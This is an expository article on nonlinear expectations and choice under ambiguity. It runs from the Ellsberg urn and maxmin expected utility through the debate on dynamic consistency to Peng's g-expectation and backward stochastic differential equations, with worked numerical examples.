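# Nonlinear expectations and dynamically consistent choice under ambiguity: g-expectation, G-expectation and their uses

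## Ambiguity, sets of probabilities and plans over time

A nonlinear expectation assigns a single number to a random payoff. Like the ordinary expected value, it gives a payoff that is never smaller than another a value at least as high, and it values a sure amount at exactly that amount. It need not be additive, so two payoffs held together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. The mathematician Shige Peng, of Shandong University, developed much of the theory from the 1990s on. Economists use it to study choice under ambiguity, where the decision maker has no single probability for the events that matter to her.

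A person who uses a single probability can plan today what to do after each possible piece of news, and she will still want to follow the plan when the news comes. Under ambiguity, when she has no single probability, she may prefer one plan in the morning and another in the afternoon, even though she had allowed for everything she learned in between. The theory is largely about when this happens and what must be given up to rule it out.

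### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball. A bet that names the ball's colour pays 100 dollars, and any other bet pays nothing. People usually choose a bet on red over a bet on blue, but a bet on "blue or green" over a bet on "red or green".

Suppose a person who chooses this way has probabilities r, b and g for the three colours. Her first choice implies r > b, but her second implies b + g > r + g, and so b > r, which is a contradiction. Her attitude to money can't explain the choices either, because there are only two prizes and anyone who prefers 100 dollars to nothing wants the better chance of winning. The second pair of bets is the first pair with 100 dollars added if green is drawn. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility with subjective probabilities its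 standard axioms in 1954, held that an outcome common to two options should not affect the choice between them. The usual choices violate this rule, which he called the sure-thing principle.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, treated such choices as deliberate and orderly, but concluded that nobody can infer probabilities from them, even approximately. He wrote that people who choose this way act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they do not really expect the worst. Ellsberg tried the bets on colleagues, and some of them, including Savage himself, broke the axioms and stood by their choices.

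Ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 urn experiments and found that the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8 to 93 percent, with a mean of 56.6 percent. In the experiments that screened out indifference, the mean was 51.2 percent. Subjects in any such experiment may suspect that the experimenter filled the urn against them. To address this, Oechssler and Roomets determined the two unknown colours by letting balls bounce through a board of nails that the subjects had hammered in themselves. About 40 percent of subjects still avoided the ambiguous colour, and about a quarter chose it.

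Newer evidence suggests even more variety. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who had repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, one for each of three states, knowing only that one state had probability 1/3. A model that puts extra weight on the worse of the two ambiguous payoffs better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of the subjects, while a single uniform probability did better for 44.8 percent. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average, and Dembo and colleagues warn against using any one model for everyone.

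### Valuing a bet by its lowest expected utility

One way to make sense of the usual choices is to give the chooser a set of probability measures, called priors, in place of one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that she value an act f (anything whose outcome depends on the state of the world) by its lowest expected utility over a set C of priors:

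V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

Here u is her utility for outcomes and E_P is the expected value under the prior P. She then picks the act with the highest V, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) model the urn with the set of probabilities in which red has probability 1/3 and blue has any probability from 1/6 to 1/2, which corresponds to 15 to 45 blue balls. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The bet on "red or green" wins with probability one minus that of blue, so its lowest expected value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The values of the four bets are as follows.

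| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Going by the lowest value, she takes red over blue and "blue or green" over "red or green", which are exactly the usual choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy a short list of axioms, most of them standard (for example, she can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive). The two axioms that matter most are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence weakens the classical independence axiom, which requires that if she prefers f to g, she still prefers f after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any other act. Certainty-independence requires this only for mixtures with a constant act. Uncertainty aversion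 requires that if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.

The urn shows why the classical axiom is too strong here. The bets on blue and on green are each worth 1/6 to her. If a fair coin decides which of the two she holds, her chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, under every prior in the set. The mixture is worth twice as much as either bet because each bet is most likely to win under the prior that is worst for the other. The classical axiom rules out this gain from hedging.

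The theory does not fix the size of the set of priors, and how much the experiments count against the maxmin rule depends on that size. If the probability of blue ranges only from 0.30 to 0.37, a maxmin chooser still prefers to bet on red but would give up very little to do so. Mild ambiguity aversion is therefore consistent with the rule. Ambiguity seeking is harder to reconcile with it, because no set of priors makes a maxmin chooser prefer the bet on blue merely because blue is ambiguous.

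### Information and consistency

A description of a plan must specify what the decision maker will know and when. Suppose a share's price moves up or down in each of two periods. The four possible histories are up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. At date 0 she cannot tell them apart. At date 1 she has seen the first move and can separate the two histories that begin with "up" from the two that begin with "down". At date 2 she knows which of the four occurred. This sequence of finer and finer divisions of the histories is called a filtration, and it can be drawn as a tree with a node for each situation she might be in.

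The filtration is fixed from the start, so she knows today what kind of information she will receive at each date, but not its content. With a different filtration on the same four histories, she might learn at date 1 only whether the two moves will go in the same direction. That would be a different tree, and a rule for choice that behaves well on one tree need not behave well on the other.

A plan specifies a payoff for every history. At each node the decision maker ranks plans given what she knows there, and this ranking is her conditional preference. Epstein and Schneider impose two conditions on these rankings.

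- **Consequentialism.** The ranking at a node depends only on what the plans deliver in the histories that are still possible there. Once the price has gone up, what a plan would have paid after a fall no longer counts. (Epstein and Schneider make this part of their axiom on conditional preference.)
- **Dynamic consistency.** Suppose that two plans deliver the same things up to and including today, and that tomorrow she will rank the first at least as high as the second whatever she learns. Then she ranks the first at least as high today. If she will strictly prefer it after some event that she does not regard as impossible, she strictly prefers it today.

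These demands are separate. A person might carry out every plan she makes, but only by letting payoffs that can no longer occur influence her choices. Someone who considers only what can still happen at each decision might keep abandoning her plans. Epstein and Schneider admit that dynamic consistency can be limiting, but point out that without it the theory does not determine behaviour unless it also specifies how to resolve conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves.

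An expected-utility maximiser who updates by Bayes' rule meets both conditions, and the reason is the law of iterated expectations. Suppose that a plan yields utility 100 after up-up, 20 after up-down, 60 after down-up and 0 after down-down. She thinks the first move is up with probability 0.6. After an up move she gives another up move probability 0.7, and after a down move she gives an up move probability 0.5. Working backwards:

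- after "up", the plan is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76;
- after "down", it is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30;
- today, it is worth 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 30 = 57.6.

If she averages directly over the four histories, whose probabilities are 0.42, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.20, she again gets 42 + 3.6 + 12 + 0 = 57.6. In symbols, E[X] = E[E[X | F₁]], where F₁ is what she knows at date 1. This implies consistency, because a rival plan worth at least 76 after "up" and at least 30 after "down" must be worth at least 57.6 when averaged with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Conversely, Epstein and Schneider note that preferences satisfying expected utility at every node are dynamically consistent only if she updates by Bayes' rule.

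The argument relies on her using the same probabilities throughout. With a set of priors, the two calculations can disagree, because the prior that gives a plan its lowest value today may differ from the one that gives it its lowest value after "up". The three-colour urn produces a reversal if someone announces, before the payout, whether the ball is green. A valuation for which the two calculations always agree has the tower property, also called time consistency. Ordinary expectations have it automatically, but nonlinear expectations need further conditions.

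### Sublinear expectations

In general, a nonlinear expectation is a functional, written Ê here, that assigns a number to each random payoff and satisfies two axioms:

1. *Monotonicity*: if X ≥ Y in every state, then Ê[X] ≥ Ê[Y].
2. *Constant preservation*: Ê[c] = c for every constant c.

These leave a great deal of freedom. Peng (2007), in *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty*, works with the narrower class of sublinear expectations, which satisfy two more:

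3. *Sub-additivity*: Ê[X + Y] ≤ Ê[X] + Ê[Y].
4. *Positive homogeneity*: Ê[λX] = λÊ[X] for every λ ≥ 0.

Sub-additivity and constant preservation imply translation invariance, Ê[X + c] = Ê[X] + c, which means that adding a sure amount c raises the value by c. The two properties directly give Ê[X + c] ≤ Ê[X] + c. Applying them to X = (X + c) + (−c) gives Ê[X] ≤ Ê[X + c] − c, which rearranges to the reverse inequality.

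The axioms do not mention probability, yet a set of priors is hiding in them. Peng proves that for every sublinear expectation there is a set Q of probability measures such that

Ê[X] = max { E_P[X] : P in Q }

for every bounded payoff X in the space on which Ê is defined. (The measures need only be finitely additive, a technical weakening of the usual definition.) The converse is easy to check: the highest expected value over any set of priors satisfies all four axioms. So a sublinear expectation and an upper expectation over a set of priors are the same thing. The proof takes a payoff X₀ and uses a separation theorem for convex sets to find a prior whose expected value equals Ê at X₀ and never exceeds Ê anywhere else. Collecting one such prior for each X₀ gives the set.

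Gilboa and Schmeidler had used the same kind of separation argument two decades earlier, only upside down. Their functional is superlinear (the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values), and they represent it as a minimum. The difference is one of sign. Peng's X is a loss, and a risk supervisor who is unsure which probability is right wants the highest expected loss. A cautious chooser who looks at a gain wants the lowest expected gain. To get from one to the other, turn the gain into a loss, take the highest value and change the sign back:

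lowest expected value of X = −Ê[−X].

For the bet on blue, −X has expected value between −1/2 and −1/6. The highest of these is −1/6, so the cautious value is 1/6, as in the table. The same calculation applied to utilities gives maxmin expected utility, V(f) = −Ê[−u(f)]. The lowest and highest expected values of X that the set of priors allows are −Ê[−X] and Ê[X], here 1/6 and 1/2. They are equal when the mean of the payoff is unambiguous.

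### Drift and volatility

Much of the theory runs in continuous time, where the standard model of randomness is Brownian motion. Brownian motion can be built from a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by one unit at each step on the toss of a fair coin. If the steps become smaller and more frequent while the variance over a year stays the same, the path becomes continuous in the limit. Its changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the length of the period.

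Processes built from this have two adjustable features. Drift is the average rate at which the quantity changes, and volatility is the size of the random swings around that average. If a price has a drift of 5 and a volatility of 20 per year, its change over a year has mean 5 and standard deviation 20. Over a quarter, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 10, because the mean grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation in proportion to the square root of time.

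Either feature can be ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider give a discrete example, the ambiguous random walk, that is close to unknown drift. The decision maker knows that the next step is +1 or −1, but she knows only that the probability of +1 is between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ lies between 0 and 1. The average step can then be anything from −κ to κ. When κ = 0, there is no ambiguity and the process is an ordinary random walk.

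Unknown volatility is a different problem from unknown drift, because a single path is enough to determine the volatility. For the price above, the sum of the squared changes over a year approaches 400, the square of its volatility of 20, as the intervals between observations shrink. Someone who is sure that the volatility is 20 and someone who is sure that it is 30 therefore each give probability zero to an event the other regards as certain. By contrast, an estimate of the drift from one year of data has a standard error of 20 however often the price is observed, and priors that differ only by a bounded drift agree, over any finite horizon, on which events have probability zero.

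Peng has a separate construction for each case, and their names differ only in the capitalisation of one letter. The g-expectation covers unknown drift and starts from one given probability measure. Here g is a function that enters a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE), which one solves from a known random end value back to the present. The G-expectation covers unknown volatility. It is a sublinear expectation that comes from a nonlinear version of the heat equation, and Peng stresses that one cannot base it on any single given probability measure. The two are easy to confuse, especially because online encyclopedias capitalise the first letter of every title, so an entry headed "G-expectation" may describe the g-expectation.

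## The debate of 1979 to 1993: must departures from expected utility make plans unstable?

The problem of unstable plans first arose in the study of choices with known probabilities, where there is no ambiguity. Experiments had repeatedly found violations of the independence axiom, and by the 1980s many economists were building alternatives to expected utility that allowed for them. Critics answered that anyone who violates the axiom will make plans and then drop them. Their argument applies to ambiguity almost unchanged, because Savage's sure-thing principle is the counterpart of the independence axiom for events whose probabilities are not given.

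### The common-ratio tree

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the standard example in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Their subjects made hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| One stage (95 subjects) | 3,000 for sure: 80% chose it | 80% chance of 4,000: 20% |
| Both chances cut to a quarter (95 subjects) | 25% chance of 3,000: 35% | 20% chance of 4,000: 65% |
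| Two stages, choice made in advance (141 subjects) | 3,000 for sure if stage two is reached: 78% | 80% chance of 4,000 if stage two is reached: 22% |

No expected-utility maximiser makes the majority choice in both of the first two problems. If winning nothing has utility 0, choosing the sure 3,000 means u(3000) > 0.8 u(4000). Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 means 0.25 u(3000) < 0.2 u(4000), and multiplying by four gives u(3000) < 0.8 u(4000), which contradicts the first inequality. The pattern is called the common-ratio effect because the ratio of the two chances of winning is the same in both problems.

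In the two-stage game there is a 75% chance that the game ends at once and the player gets nothing. Otherwise she reaches a decision node, where she can take 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. At the start, a plan to take the 3,000 gives her a 25% chance of getting it, and a plan to gamble gives her a 20% chance of 4,000. If she shares the majority preferences and judges plans by their overall chances, she plans to gamble. If she then reaches the node, she faces the one-stage problem and takes the 3,000 instead, even though her plan already allowed for the chance of getting there.

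Kahneman and Tversky's subjects mostly avoided this trap. They had to commit before the first stage, and 78% committed to the 3,000, apparently because they ignored the first stage and never multiplied the chances. So the broken plan depends on a further assumption, reduction of compound lotteries, under which only the overall chances matter. For someone who satisfies any two of reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, the third is equivalent to the independence axiom, a result that Lapied and Toquebeuf trace to work by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Oscar Volij in the early 1990s.

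The reversal does occur when real money is at stake. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split the effect into four principles of dynamic choice and tested each with real payments. Only timing independence failed, the principle that a person makes the same choice for a node whether she commits in advance or waits until she gets there.

### Hammond's argument

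Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used such trees to make a general argument. He uses "consequentialism" to mean more than the condition defined earlier. For him, a person's behaviour in a tree must depend only on the consequences she can reach, so that redrawing the tree without changing those consequences does not change what she ends up with. He also requires her to behave at each node as she would if the tree began there.

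1. Offered S or L and nothing else, she takes S.
2. Now put this choice behind a chance move that leads to it with probability p and otherwise gives her a lottery Z. At the node she faces the same remaining tree as before, so she takes S.
3. Her behaviour therefore gives her S with probability p and Z otherwise, although she could have had L with probability p and Z otherwise.
4. Redraw the tree so that she picks one of these two mixtures at the outset. The consequences within reach are the same, so she picks the mixture with S.

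Since S, L, Z and p > 0 were arbitrary, she satisfies the independence axiom. If S is 3,000 for sure, L is an 80% chance of 4,000, Z is nothing and p is one quarter, she has to prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000, which most subjects did not. If an event of unknown probability replaces the chance move, the same steps yield a version of the sure-thing principle, which also rules out the usual Ellsberg choices.

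Hammond (2022) still holds this position in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. He starts from mistakes that a person could have foreseen, as opposed to bad luck. He proves that her preferences let her explain her behaviour in every finite tree as avoiding such mistakes if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle. He notes that this excludes Gilboa and Schmeidler's work, among others. He also contrasts his view with one of Gilboa's, that a choice is irrational for a person only if she would want to change it after someone explained the analysis to her. By that test, Ellsberg's colleagues who heard the argument and stood by their bets were not irrational.

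### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the second step. When the player reaches the node, she has already borne a 75% risk of getting nothing. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore that risk, because her valuation is a sum with one term for each outcome, and the terms for outcomes that did not happen cancel when she compares her options. Non-expected utility valuations need not be sums of this kind. Machina's player therefore still values her options as parts of the original lottery, including the branches that did not occur. At the node she compares a 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000, as she did at the start, and gambles as planned, so she is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist.

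He illustrates this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. The daughter wins, and the son points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving the treat outright, so she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. Nobody thinks her unreasonable, even though her choice depends on an outcome that can no longer occur.

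The example is persuasive, but this may be because it involves fairness. If "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat", an expected-utility maximiser can act as the mother does. It is harder to see why a player who could take 3,000 should gamble because she might have been knocked out earlier. Machina's rule also needs a starting date, because a player has borne countless risks before any particular game, and her choice under the rule depends on how many of them she includes.

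The reply has found little support as a description of behaviour. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) gave three groups the same decision after different histories of risk and found no evidence that the history affected the choice. They call their test clean and harsh. This result does not settle whether people ought to take account of risks they have borne.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

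Someone who judges her options afresh at each node will sometimes want to depart from her earlier plan, and what she does then depends on whether she anticipated this. Suppose she values a chance p of winning x at w(p) × x, where the weight w is 0.6 for a chance of 80%, 0.29 for 25%, 0.26 for 20% and 1 for certainty. A sure payment lowers the value of anything she holds by the amount of the payment. At the start, she prefers the plan to gamble, worth 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040 to her, to the plan to take the money, worth 0.29 × 3,000 = 870. At the node, she prefers the money, worth 3,000, to the gamble, worth 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400.

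A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best at the moment and never expects to change her mind. She plans to gamble but then takes the 3,000.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her own behaviour and picks, in the economist Robert Strotz's words, "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow" (quoted in Siniscalchi 2010, *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*). Strotz introduced the idea in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The sophisticated chooser knows that she would take the 3,000, so the tree is worth only 870 to her, and she would pay up to 170 to bind herself to the gamble.

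The resolute chooser, whom the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, gambles at the node because she planned to, even though she would prefer the money if she judged the choice afresh. Machina's player behaves the same way here. Rabinowicz (1995) treats both as people who fit their later preferences to the plan they have chosen, and points out that such a person can be both resolute and sophisticated.

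One of Siniscalchi's trees shows the same differences under ambiguity. Take the three-colour urn with the same priors as before, so the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. Someone will announce whether the ball is green. If it is, the player receives 1; otherwise she bets on red or on blue, and a correct bet pays 1. Before the announcement she can instead sign a safe contract that pays 1 if the ball is green and 1/2 otherwise. At the start, the lowest expected value is 2/3 for the plan to bet on blue, 7/12 for the contract and 1/2 for the plan to bet on red.

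Suppose she then hears "not green" and updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule. The probability of red now lies between 2/5 and 2/3, and that of blue between 1/3 and 3/5. She compares the lowest values, 2/5 and 1/3, and prefers red. The naive chooser turns the contract down in order to bet on blue but ends up betting on red, which was the worst of the three options at the start. The sophisticated chooser signs the contract, and the resolute chooser bets on blue.

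Strotz described the sophisticated chooser as a succession of selves playing a game against one another, and many economists disliked dividing a person in this way. Siniscalchi shows that the division is unnecessary, because an observer who knows how the chooser ranks whole decision trees at the start, including trees with some branches removed, can work out everything she will do.

### Can a dealer exploit her?

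An inconsistent person can lose money to a money pump, a series of trades, each of which she welcomes, that leaves her worse off for certain. Suppose the player with the weights above owns a ticket that pays 3,000 if she gets through the first stage, which is worth 870 to her. For a fee of 100, a dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her the 80% chance of 4,000 at the same point. That is worth 1,040 − 100 = 940 to her, so she accepts. If she fails the first stage, she has lost 100. If she gets through, the dealer offers her the 3,000 ticket back for a further 500. She accepts again, because 3,000 − 500 = 2,500 is more than the 2,400 at which she now values the 80% chance of 4,000. After both fees she has 2,400, where her original ticket would have paid 3,000. She is worse off in either case, and the dealer takes no risk.

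Gustafsson (2022) holds that money-pump arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility, but this one works only on a naive chooser. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second trade, realises that she would be paying twice to get her own ticket back, and refuses the first trade. A resolute chooser makes the first trade and refuses the second, so she has paid 100 for a gamble she wanted.

But a sophisticated chooser can also lose money. Suppose she faces the original tree and can pay 100 at the start to have the gamble fixed in advance. She pays, because 940 is better than 870. The tree also allowed her to get the same gamble for free by choosing it when she reached the node, so compared with that plan she loses 100 for certain. Her defenders answer that the cheaper plan was never open to her, since she would not have carried it out. Hammond's side counts every path through the tree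 as open. The two sides disagree about whether a person deciding today should predict her future choices or treat them as something she can settle now, and no arrangement of bets will resolve that.

She may also turn down free information. If she can avoid learning the first stage's outcome until after she has chosen, she will gamble, and she would pay up to 170 to avoid learning it earlier. An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid information. Siniscalchi finds the behaviour less odd than it looks, because the information comes with the freedom to act on it, and she is paying to avoid that freedom. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, likewise concludes that people turn information down only when accepting it would compromise other information they had expected to receive.

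*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) proves that, in its setting, a person is dynamically consistent exactly when nobody can make her accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. It also proves that someone who rarely departs from Bayes' rule can suffer only small certain losses. The exploitation argument is therefore a good reason not to be naive, but a much weaker reason to obey the independence axiom.

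### The theorem of Epstein and Le Breton

Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton then asked, in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (1993), what dynamic consistency requires of a person's beliefs. They replace Savage's sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency and keep his other axioms. They prove that, as Wang (2003) puts it, the updating rule must be Bayesian, meaning that the person has a single probability and conditions it on what she learns.

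The reason is easiest to see for bets on a single prize, if we also assume consequentialism. Say that a person thinks A more likely than B if she would rather bet on A. This ranking can come from a probability only if it is additive: if C overlaps with neither A nor B, then A is more likely than B exactly when "A or C" is more likely than "B or C".

Suppose that she prefers the bet on A to the bet on B, and that she will learn tomorrow whether C has happened. Both bets lose if C has happened. If it has not, she must still rank A at least as high as B, because otherwise dynamic consistency would have made her prefer B today. Now suppose that both bets also win if C happens. Consequentialism implies that this change does not affect her ranking after "not C". After "C" the two bets are equally good, since both have won. Dynamic consistency then implies that she ranks "A or C" at least as high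 as "B or C" today, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. The usual choices in the urn violate this, with red as A, blue as B and green as C.

Repeating the argument for every event C shows that the whole ranking is additive. Savage's remaining axioms, one of which lets the decision maker divide the possible states into events as unlikely as she likes, then ensure that exactly one probability fits the ranking. After learning "not C", she ranks A and B as she did before, as Bayes' rule requires.

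The theorem is about beliefs, and it does not rule out every departure from expected utility. Machina's player has a single probability and stays consistent by taking into account the risks she has already borne. The result is more restrictive under ambiguity. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, states that preferences that are sensitive to ambiguity must violate either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. In one line of later work, researchers give up consequentialism and look for other ways to update.

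### Consistency for one filtration

However, the proof uses a different filtration for each event C, because it needs a tree in which the person first learns whether C has happened. A real decision problem usually has only one filtration. If she knows that she will not learn whether the ball is green until the bets are settled, learning that it is not green cannot make her abandon any plan.

Suppose instead that the announcement is "red" or "not red". Every prior in the set gives red the probability 1/3, and after "not red" the probability of blue lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A bet on "red or blue" is worth 1 after "red" and 1/4 after "not red", so working backwards gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is also its lowest expected value at the start. The two calculations agree for every other payoff too, because the worst prior after "not red" is also the worst one at the start. The ambiguity-averse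 person is therefore consistent under this announcement, although she was inconsistent under the other one with the same set of priors.

Epstein and Schneider later used this possibility. They fix the filtration and ask which sets of priors are dynamically consistent for it. Their answer is the sets that satisfy a condition called rectangularity.

Fixing the filtration is restrictive when several people are involved. In *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, Aryal and Stauber (2014) describe a game in which player 1 chooses L, R or O. Player 2 is nearly certain that player 1 will choose R but allows a probability of up to ε for anything else. O ends the game and gives player 2 a payoff of −1. After L or R, player 2 chooses M or N without knowing which of the two player 1 chose. M gives player 2 a payoff of 101 after R and 0 after L, while N gives 100 after R and 101 after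 L.

In advance, the worst case is O, which player 2 cannot affect, so player 2 plans to play M because it yields an extra unit after R. By player 2's turn, O has been ruled out and the worst case for M is L. If ε is above 1/102, player 2 now wants to play M with a probability of only 1/102. A larger set of priors, built to suit player 2's filtration, removes this conflict between the plan and the later choice. But when Aryal and Stauber add a third player who has the same beliefs about player 1 and learns different things during the game, the set that keeps player 2 consistent does not keep player 3 consistent.

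## Peng's g-expectation and unknown drift, 1990 to 2002

Peng's g-expectation is also defined on a single filtration, generated by a Brownian motion B. At each date the decision maker knows only the path of B so far. On this filtration she can be averse to ambiguity and still satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency.

### Working backwards on a tree

A random walk shows the idea. Let the walk move up or down by √h in each period of length h, measured in years, so that it approaches Brownian motion as h shrinks. With h = 1/4, each move is 0.5. Suppose the decision maker thinks that the probability of an up move lies between 0.425 and 0.575 and may change from one period to the next. She faces the payoffs from the earlier example: 100 after up-up, 20 after up-down, 60 after down-up and 0 after down-down. Taking the lowest expected value at every node, she gets:

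- after "up", 0.425 × 100 + 0.575 × 20 = 54;
- after "down", 0.425 × 60 + 0.575 × 0 = 25.5;
- today, 0.425 × 54 + 0.575 × 25.5 = 37.6.

With a fair coin the value today would be 45.

At each node, the lowest value is the simple average of tomorrow's two values minus 0.075 times the gap between them. After "up", for instance, it is 60 − 0.075 × 80 = 54. To state the rule for any h, write Y_up and Y_down for tomorrow's two values and measure her exposure to the next move by Z = (Y_up − Y_down)/(2√h). If the probability of an up move lies between (1 − k√h)/2 and (1 + k√h)/2, today's value is

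Y = (Y_up + Y_down)/2 + g(Z)h, where g(z) = −k|z|.

The example uses k = 0.3. The deduction depends only on how much is at stake in the next move, and it is zero when nothing is at stake.

Other functions g give other ways of valuing payoffs. Each must satisfy g(0) = 0, so that a sure amount keeps its value, and must be no steeper than 1/√h, or a better payoff could get a lower value. *Backward stochastic difference equations on lattices with application to market equilibrium analysis* (2023) gives conditions under which such recursions, on trees whose branches rejoin, define a consistent nonlinear expectation.

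### Backward stochastic differential equations

As the periods shrink, the recursion turns into a backward stochastic differential equation, or BSDE:

Y_t = X + ∫_t^T g(s, Z_s) ds − ∫_t^T Z_s dB_s

Here X is the payoff at the final date T and Y_t is its value at date t. The first integral adds up the adjustments g(Z)h over the remaining periods. The second adds up exposure times the movement of B, which gives the total effect of the news between t and T. The function g is called the driver.

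An ordinary differential equation can be solved backwards from a known end value, but this fails when the end value is random. If g is zero and the last integral is left out, the equation gives Y_t = X at every date. But Y_t may depend only on the path up to t, and X is not known until T. The last integral removes from X the effect of news that arrives after t. This requires exactly the right exposure Z to that news at every moment, so the solution has to include Z as well as Y.

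When g is zero, Y_t is the ordinary conditional expectation of X. For example, if X = B_T², then Y_t = B_t² + (T − t) and the exposure is Z_t = 2B_t, so Y is more sensitive to the next move in B when B is further from zero. One equation can determine both Y and Z because their values at t can depend only on the path of B up to t. By the martingale representation theorem, any payoff with finite variance on the Brownian filtration equals its expected value plus the gains from a unique strategy of betting on the movements of B.

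Jean-Michel Bismut had introduced such equations for linear g. Étienne Pardoux and Peng dealt with nonlinear g in 1990, and also let g depend on the current value Y. They assumed that X has finite variance, that g(t, 0, 0) is square-integrable, and that g is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K

|g(t, y, z) − g(t, y′, z′)| ≤ K(|y − y′| + |z − z′|).

Under these conditions the equation has exactly one solution (Y, Z), which can be found by successive approximation. Substituting a guess for Y and Z into g turns the first integral into a known random amount. The representation theorem then yields a new Y and Z, which become the next guess. The Lipschitz condition ensures that the guesses converge to the same pair from any starting point.

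### The g-expectation and its properties

In 1997 Peng added the condition g(t, y, 0) = 0. He called the solution's initial value, Y_0, the g-expectation of X, written E_g[X], and its value at time t, Y_t, the conditional g-expectation of X, written E_g[X | F_t]. According to Ma and Yao, the theory of expected utility was his original motive.

Under the extra condition, constants keep their value, because Y = c and Z = 0 solve the equation when X = c. The other properties are almost as easy to prove.

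The g-expectation has the tower property, E_g[E_g[X | F_t]] = E_g[X]. To prove this, let (Y, Z) solve the equation for X, and treat Y_t as a payoff at T. This payoff is known at t, so between t and T its value stays at Y_t with zero exposure, which solves the equation by the condition on g. Before t, the original pair (Y, Z) solves it. The solution is unique, so Y_t and X have the same value today.

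g-expectation is monotone by the comparison theorem for BSDEs, which states that if X ≥ X′, then Y_t ≥ Y′_t at every date. On the tree, this holds because each backward step gives both of tomorrow's values a positive weight, as long as g is not too steep. A Lipschitz g meets this requirement once the steps are small enough. Because both weights are positive, the theorem also has a strict form: if X ≥ X′ and the two have the same value today, they are equal with probability one. Zheng (2023), in *On g-expectations and filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations*, proved that comparison usually holds whenever the solution is unique, so most of the theory depends on uniqueness.

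If an agent knows at time t that an event A has occurred, her value for X does not depend on what X would have paid had A not occurred. Peng (2005) made this an axiom in *Dynamically Consistent Nonlinear Evaluations and Expectations*. Decision theorists call this property consequentialism. The tower property and strict monotonicity together give dynamic consistency.

This does not contradict the theorem of Epstein and Le Breton, whose proof needs a different filtration for each event. A conditional g-expectation is defined only for the information from the path of B up to some date. For example, it does not give the payoff's value to an agent who learns only whether B will finish above 1.

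Peng notes that the valuation is an ordinary expectation exactly when g is linear in z and does not depend on y, and that it is concave exactly when g is. Jiang (2008), in *Convexity, translation invariance and subadditivity for g-expectations and related risk measures*, proved the condition for translation invariance without assuming that g is continuous in time.

| Driver g | Valuation |
|---|---|
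| zero whenever z = 0 | a sure amount is worth itself |
| independent of y | translation invariance |
| independent of y and linear in z | ordinary expectation, with a known drift |
| concave in y and z | a mixture is worth at least the mixture of the values |
| independent of y and sublinear in z | sublinear expectation |

The driver k|z| is sublinear and gives a highest expected value, while −k|z| gives the lowest, which is the cautious value.

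One can also recover the driver g from an agent's valuations. Her value for an exposure of z to B over a very short period h differs from its ordinary expected value by approximately g(z)h. Zengjing Chen showed that two people who agree on the value of every payoff must have the same g. Starting from this result, Briand, Coquet and colleagues studied what an inequality between two people's valuations implies about their drivers, in *A Converse Comparison Theorem for BSDEs and Related Properties of g-Expectation*. Peng suggests using such tests to find an actual agent's g.

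### The worst drift

Take g(z) = −k|z| and let the payoff be B_T itself. Its exposure to B is always 1, so the equation becomes

Y_t = B_T − k(T − t) − (B_T − B_t) = B_t − k(T − t).

With k = 0.3 and T = 1, the value of B_T today is −0.3, although its ordinary expected value is 0. The opposite payoff, −B_T, has an exposure of −1 and a value of −B_t − k(T − t), which is also −0.3 today. The two payoffs always cancel, so together they are worth 0, but their separate values add up to −0.6. A person with these values would refuse either side of the bet, even for free.

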